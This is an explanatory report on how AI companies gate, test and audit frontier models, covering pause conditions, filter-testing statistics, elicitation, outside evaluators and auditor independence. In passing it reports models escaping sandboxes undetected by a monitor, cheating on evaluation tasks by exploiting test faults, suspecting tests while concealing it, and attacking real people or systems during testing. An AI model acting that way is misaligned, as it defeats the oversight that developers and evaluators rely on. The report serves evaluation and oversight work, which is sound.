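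If a company finds before pretraining that its security is too weak, it can delay while there are no new weights to steal and before it has spent the money that would make it reluctant to stop. But the new model can't be tested yet, so evidence for a gate at this stage has to come from earlier models, forecasts, and inspection of the company's security.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to wait, because it had withdrawn its earlier commitment to pause. Amodei describes the company's recent actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time. His proposal includes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. His essay continues one from September that called for a slowdown (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,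 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive and found a median delay of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's overall view that this is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough.

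Both could be right, because a delay can take away a good part of one company's lead while barely slowing the field. This may be partly because Anthropic's other research continues, as does everyone else's. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic says the delay is for. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

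As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. This gives staff some time to find problems before the model can affect later ones. But the wait is shorter than the 30 days Anthropic's policy allows for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model, so Anthropic could be using such a model to help build the next one before outsiders have read about its risks.

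### When a pause counts as a gate

| What stopped | Public condition for restarting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research workloads that could run code or reach the internet | Each workload meets the new security requirements | Different for each workload |
| OpenAI: RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | None with a pass mark; staff improved security and monitoring meanwhile | Two weeks |
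| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | More evidence of alignment, and safeguards that hold up in smaller runs | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models, from 25 September | OpenAI is "confident" that it has additional safeguards | About four weeks |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic: use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days have passed | 14 days |

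One way to tell a gate from a mere pause is whether anyone could show that the company restarted too early. For OpenAI's workloads, an auditor with access probably could, by breaking into a service that supports a resumed job and checking whether that opened a way to the internet. For the September pause, nobody could, because the only condition for resuming was the company's own confidence. If OpenAI had resumed after four days rather than four weeks, critics could have called the decision reckless, but they couldn't have shown that it broke a condition.

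Anthropic's delay falls between these two cases. It blocks a definite step and has a stated purpose, but an outsider can't tell from "a higher standard" what must be true in January. Anyone with the logs can verify the 14-day wait, but the model doesn't have to meet any condition when the wait ends, so it is a waiting period rather than a gate. It would become a gate if Anthropic named the tests that staff must finish in those two weeks and the results that would extend the wait.

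A pause without conditions can still be the right decision. When agents have just broken out of a test, staff may not know what went wrong, and it would be foolish to keep a dangerous run going while a committee drafts criteria for stopping it. Staff should write the conditions during the pause, once investigators understand the cause and before anyone restarts the work. Some security details should stay private because they would help an attacker, but this doesn't justify having no fixed conditions. The developer can let an auditor see the details and publish the auditor's conclusion.

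If a gate's conditions are real, they might also keep it shut for much longer than the company planned. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company that already expects to restart in January is under pressure to choose a standard it can meet by then.

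OpenAI has since proposed that developers share such gates, so that a company that waits doesn't lose ground to one that carries on. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each of a series of thresholds that their safeguards were adequate before proceeding. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would help determine when a model had reached a threshold. Developers can measure it during pretraining, long before they could test for hacking, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do with tools. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor the model. It has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

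## What testing can show

Every gate described so far relies at some point on someone running the model and recording what it does. Testers do this for two purposes. A capability evaluation measures whether the model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold when someone tries to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to assess what a model can do before they add safeguards, and then to check separately that the safeguards are adequate. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and separately concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks.

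If a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen in a safeguard test, the safeguard has worked. If it refuses in a capability test, the testers learn nothing about what the model knows, so capability testers need a version that rarely refuses.

Careless testing makes a model look safer than it is. Testers who prompt the model badly will underestimate its abilities, and testers who attack a filter half-heartedly will overestimate how well it works. The test that takes the least effort is also the most likely to produce the result that a company with a launch date wants. Underestimating capability is probably the worse error, because under an if-then rule the company may never have to add the safeguard to a model that scores below the threshold.

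Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for instance if it saw the answers in training. Somebody usually investigates a false alarm because it delays the developer, but nobody has the same incentive to investigate a result that makes the model look safe.

### How many clean trials are enough

In the invented traceability table, requirement R1 was that the misuse filter miss at most 1 per cent of disallowed requests. Testers can send only a sample of these requests, and a filter that doesn't meet R1 can pass a small test by luck. For example, a filter that misses 2 per cent of disallowed requests has about a 13 per cent chance of stopping all 100 in a test of 100.

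Let the true miss rate be p, and let the n trials be independent of one another. The chance of seeing no misses is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean trials the bound is 0.99 per cent, so the filter just passes.

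A filter that misses one request in 300 fails the test, even though its observed miss rate is 0.33 per cent, because a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would do at least this well about one time in five. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing at most one miss in n trials is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). With 300 trials, this falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.6 per cent. To pass with one miss, the company needs about 474 trials.

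| Trials | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Meets the 1% requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% | No |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | Yes |
| 300 | 1 | About 1.6% | No |
| 474 | 1 | About 1.0% | Yes, just |
| 1,000 | 4 | About 0.9% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5 | About 1.05% | No |

This is why R1 allowed four misses in 1,000. The "95 per cent" means that a filter that misses 1 per cent or more will pass such a test at most about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a filter that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be good enough, because that likelihood also depends on how good such filters usually are.

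Small tests also fail many good filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.2 per cent, five times better than required, has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. It has about a 95 per cent chance of passing the test that allows four misses in 1,000 trials. A company that wants to avoid pointless delays therefore has its own reason to use the larger sample.

Testers also have to fix the number of trials before they start. If they see one miss in 300 and carry on to 474, the chance of passing a filter that misses exactly 1 per cent rises to about 7.5 per cent. Starting again raises it further, and ten fresh attempts at the 300-trial test would give the same filter about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The evidence should include the runs the team abandoned as well as the one it submitted.

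### Attackers do not choose requests at random

The arithmetic assumes that the test requests are independent of each other and that they are drawn from the requests the filter will receive in use, but neither assumption can be relied on.

Test requests often resemble one another. If a red team writes ten basic attacks and has a model reword each 30 times, it has 300 requests but perhaps not much more than ten independent trials. With ten trials and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26 per cent. Rewording is still useful for checking whether a filter depends on particular phrases, but a reviewer who sees only "300 trials, 0 misses" can't tell whether the trials were independent or reworded versions of a few attacks.

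Testers also cannot sample attacks that people have not yet invented. An attacker reads the refusal, changes the request and tries again. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should do better, because they learn from each failure. When one finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the filter's miss rate for them may be close to 100 per cent. A filter with this weakness could still pass R1 in a fair test.

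The bound therefore applies only to how the filter handles requests from the particular source used in the test. It is good evidence that a new version of the filter is no worse than the last one on familiar attacks, and it can reveal that someone forgot to switch the filter on. It is fairly weak evidence about how the filter would handle determined attackers.

To test whether a filter resists jailbreaks, a gate needs testers who are free to adapt their attacks, and a record of how hard they tried: their skills, hours, knowledge of the filter and number of attempts. A result such as "Four specialists found no general jailbreak in 200 hours" can't be turned into a percentage, but another team can judge whether 200 hours was a serious effort and then try for 400. A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because it shows that a weakness exists.

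The safeguard also changes after release. In October 2024 Anthropic described its ASL-3 plans as four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a procedure for detecting and fixing new jailbreaks. The last layer included quickly retraining the filters on new attacks. If a developer relies on such repairs, testers should measure them too, for example by using a new jailbreak without warning and timing how long staff take to notice and block it. A filter with a few holes that staff close within an hour might be safer than a stronger one they repair once a month, although an hour could be enough for someone who needs only one answer.

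### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may give it better instructions, more time, suitable tools or several attempts. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the twelve frameworks in force in December 2025 included an intention to avoid underestimating models' full capabilities in evaluations. The frameworks from Naver, Magic, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

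The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change a test result. A model that solves a hacking problem on 20 per cent of attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If an attacker can easily see which attempt worked, the higher figure is the better measure of the danger.

Even a developer that has promised to do this may fall short. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It had disclosed the gaps in its internal report, and it began to track such gaps systematically. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model was low. That may have been right, but it was estimating the effect of these techniques when it could have measured it by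 using them.

A capability evaluation should use a version of the model that rarely refuses, but a safeguard test needs the exact combination of model, filters and tools that the company plans to release. Testing an early version can mislead in either case, because later training may add abilities or weaken refusals.

A result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how easily a reader can confuse what a model can do with how often it does it. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with safeguards switched off, in simulated sandboxes watched by an automated monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of the escape attempts the model carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure is the better measure of what the model can do when it tries, but it leaves out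 refusals, which made up 64 per cent of the model's runs. If the model refused about as often in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, it escaped undetected in roughly 16 per cent of all runs there, which is the better measure of how often this version did so when asked. Because AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards, neither figure is the rate to expect from the released product.

### When the tests become too easy

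A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. For instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder the problems would have to be for the model to fail.

This is a particular problem for gates because developers have often used easy tests to rule out danger. Anthropic could no longer do this in biology once its models passed most of the quick knowledge tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The gate then depends much more on tests of the safeguards, which attackers complicate.

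Developers can move to harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on the tests for High and for Critical biological capability. For cybersecurity, it covers only the tests for Critical, presumably because nobody still doubts that these models are at least High. But harder tests take longer to build and run. They also contain fewer problems, so each problem has a larger effect on the result.

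METR (2026) ran into this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's general release. It wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task did not allow. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

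| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring honest work, but it could badly understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it properly. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying mostly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores from OpenAI rather than on its own test. That conclusion seems reasonable.

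Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its research threshold also depended on assessments that Anthropic called "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. This is a good response when a test no longer gives a clear answer, because less then depends on the company's judgment about the threshold.

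Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

### Models that suspect a test

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A good result from such a test shows how the model behaves when it thinks someone may be watching. A model with good aims and one that is merely careful could both produce that result, so it is much weaker evidence than the same result from a model that did not suspect a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to still treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even if the model seems to think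 the situation is simulated.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

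### What outside testers add

Outside testers have no launch date to meet and may use methods the developer's staff haven't thought of. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect wider access for these testers to reduce false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that nobody detects. Outside testers can also check whether the developer's thresholds and methods make sense, if they are allowed to see them.

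The most obvious limit is time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers generally get days rather than weeks, although some assessments last more than 20 working days. A week is enough to run an existing set of tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to find out whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the set-up. Elicitation is therefore likely to be weak, even when the testers are independent.

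The same paper divides access into three levels:

| Level | What testers can do and see | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
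| AL3 | Examine the model fully and train it further, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

By the last criterion, any test whose result determines whether a gate opens would justify AL3. Testers usually get much less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could send requests to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and read the model's raw reasoning. This access was generous by past standards, but it did not include the model's internals.

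More access also improves the statistics. Limits on how many requests testers may send can prevent them from collecting enough trials for a significant result. Testers who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers get a less noisy estimate from the same number of trials. Deeper access also matters for detecting test awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so testers who read only what it wrote would have missed nearly all of these cases. Models' reasoning may also become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

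Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outside testers access. A tester who can switch off a model's safeguards has a dangerous tool, and one who studies its filters learns how to defeat them. Company staff also have to supervise the testers. Charnock and colleagues think that measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and secure document rooms, can address most of these problems. Tests can also go wrong. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task.

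Restrictions on what testers may publish also limit what testing can show. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the public account. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for secrets, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

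The developer also chooses who tests. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations in September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, which tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time. American bodies vetted Mythos 5.1, and AISI later tested its successor before release. Still, AISI's earlier results on Anthropic's models could not show whether version 5.1 was better or worse.

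Testing a finished model shortly before launch also comes too late for some risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, and Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of the final version could have caught this. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken a step in this direction early in 2026, when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

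Anthropic went further in October, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They should have time to repeat doubtful tests and try unreleased models. However, Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, and six people will have to choose which of the company's many models and tests to examine.

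## What inspection and audit can show

Some requirements concern the company more than the model. Apollo Research's examples are whether a developer's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds when a model behaves worryingly. Running the model won't answer either question. That takes an inspection of records and settings, or an audit that compares what people did with what the rules required.

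### Checking who can reach the weights

In October 2024 Anthropic described how it planned to control access to its model weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to answer a prompt on a hardware security device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Suppose the fictional company in the traceability table adopts these controls and adds its own rule that the head of security must review the access list every quarter.

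A red team testing whether the weights can be stolen might start from one researcher's laptop and spend two weeks trying to copy the files. If it fails, the company has decent evidence that its security holds against that kind of attacker, but it has learned very little about who has access. For example, 30 people who left a project in the spring might still be able to open the files, and the red team would miss this unless it happened to start from one of their laptops.

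An inspector would probably find those 30 people by comparing the access list with the project's current staff. The inspector would also search the logs for visits without a stated reason. But the logs contain only what the system records, so if a flaw in the storage software lets someone copy the weights without signing in, neither the list nor the logs will show it. A red team would have a better chance of finding that flaw.

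An auditor checks the company's records against its rule. The policy calls for four reviews a year, so the auditor asks for the records of all four and finds that nobody did the summer one. An inspector who reads today's list might never learn this. But if all four reviews had taken place, and the head of security had spent two minutes on each and renewed every name, the audit would find no violation and the 30 people would still have access.

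Requirement R2 in the invented table depends on inspection alone. A company seriously worried about theft would add a row for the red team's attack and another for the quarterly reviews.

### Following the rules and being right

An audit of procedure checks whether people followed the rules, and a review of substance checks whether their conclusion is right. A company can pass the audit by completing every step on time and still release a dangerous model. It can also fail the audit because it finished its tests three days late, even though the model it releases is safe.

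Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) provides for both. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check, for example, whether the company published a Risk Report in the past six months, gave the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and sent the board its quarterly updates on possible violations. Two competent reviewers should reach the same answers to such questions. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings, and its detailed rules on choosing reviewers cover only reviews of Risk Reports.

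In October 2024, Anthropic had already reviewed its own procedure over its first year under the policy. It listed the late tests, the missing elicitation techniques and the unproven safety margin as lapses. It also listed a change to its autonomy tests, in which staff had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, as one reading of an ambiguous rule required. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better.

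Anthropic volunteered a three-day delay, which suggests that it was not trying to hide its failings. The changes it then made are less reassuring. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better, but also that its rules needed more flexibility. It replaced specifics such as using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers. The new duty is much harder to audit, because two reviewers could easily disagree about how hard an attacker would try. An outside reviewer might have asked whether the company should change its conduct instead of the rule.

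### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

For substance, Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports as a regular practice. A full external review is compulsory whenever two conditions hold together:

- Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- The redactions remove so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether Anthropic is right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make this finding.

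Even when neither condition holds, Anthropic must arrange a public or private review if the trust requests one. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks it should next time.

Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules bar reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The company wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Reviewers must judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are justified, and they must recommend ways to reduce the risk. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about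 how Anthropic treated them.

The external review can finish after the decision it concerns. The board and the trust get the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. By then, a launch that depended on the report could be five weeks old. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

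An earlier review can improve the evidence. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models, it asked outsiders to examine how it was estimating the worst that a malicious user could train the models to do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed its final training experiments in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it declined the others.

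METR has completed at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or parts of them. In the first, METR (2025) examined a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's staff read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. They were checking Anthropic's argument rather than building their own from scratch, so they could also have missed a danger that Anthropic's staff had overlooked.

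In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 twice, because Anthropic revised the report between the two reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts would benefit from more analysis. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of the February Risk Report, again in an original and an updated version. For the May review, Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions.

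METR's two reviews of the August report differed in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data. In that review, METR agreed the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If outsiders with that much access can doubt Anthropic's judgment about an early warning, they might also doubt its judgment about the full threshold. A compulsory review depends on that judgment unless the trust requests one.

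### Auditing a company against a standard

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much more ambitious kind of audit. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how its managers make safety decisions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues believed that this kind of auditing did not yet exist.

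Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels because audits differ in how much they can prove. At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. This is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest examples. At Level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

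Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, an assurance The Decoder describes as "treaty-grade". Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. An AI company could similarly show its auditors a well-guarded computing cluster without mentioning another. METR's recent work inside Anthropic seems closer to Level 2 than to Level 1, although it focused on one kind of risk.

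The labels also address a problem seen in financial auditing, where the public tends to think a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Evidence in a traceability table needs an expiry condition for the same reason.

An audit also needs a standard. For many questions about frontier AI, the most specific standard is the developer's own framework, so an auditor can show only that the company did what it promised. This favours companies that make vague promises, because those are hard to break. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and criteria. They also propose a non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, that would hold auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation.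 That would help, but someone would still have to write standards for dangers that engineers only partly understand, and keep them current.

### OpenAI opens its training to outsiders

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI set out four areas for them to assess. The first is the safety case for each stage from training to public release. Assessors are to check both substance (whether the evidence holds up) and procedure (whether the team followed the safety case's conditions). They are also to ask whether OpenAI's training methods reward deception or cheating. In the second area, assessors try to defeat the company's safeguards with partial knowledge of how the safeguards work.

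OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four organisations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research and Transluce give their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two projects.

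| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
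| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

These projects give outside testers access to models well before release, which they rarely had before. The projects cover less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

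OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme and still point out that it doesn't meet the pledge, which seems right. The rule about conversations is the worst restriction, because the people an assessor most needs to hear from may not be the ones management would suggest. In the invented company, the engineer who knows about a second copy of the weights would have to let management know before explaining where it is.

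The six METR employees in Anthropic's offices can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests, partly because of how the tests were set up.

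Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publish a summary. This addresses most of the worry about leaks, but not all of the worry about escaped models. Still, reading an access log can't release an agent onto the internet, so the August incidents are a poor reason to restrict inspections.

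Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company restricted information for a good reason or for its own convenience. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for an independent audit by METR and the research organisation Redwood. To make such questions easier to answer, Transluce will publish what additional access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI still decides whether to grant the requests.

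### Independence and competence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's rules for reviewers would exclude someone who lives with an Anthropic employee, but not someone who has lunch with one every day.

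The point about authority is the strongest of the three. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The check could therefore be weakest when Anthropic most wants to avoid one. METR's work still has some value, and it did publish a doubt about Anthropic's threshold.

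Auditors can also depend on AI companies for money. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors have only a few possible large clients. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm. AVERI, the institute that Brundage runs to promote independent audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

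Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would still depend on the companies they audit, but readers would be able to see that dependence.

Independent reviewers are also of little use if they lack the necessary skills, and no small team has them all. Someone who can tell when a model is faking good behaviour may know little about access controls or pathogens. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and its policy lets it divide a Risk Report among reviewers as long as every section has at least one reader. The risk is that each specialist relies on the others. For example, the security reviewer might assume that a model won't try to escape, while the alignment reviewer accepts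 some doubt about the model's aims because, according to the security section, it can't escape.

### Freedom to publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The contracts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor who found something alarming before a launch therefore needed permission to tell anyone outside OpenAI.

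The newer terms restrict reviewers less. Apollo says its November 2026 agreement lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis that METR's embedded team will publish.

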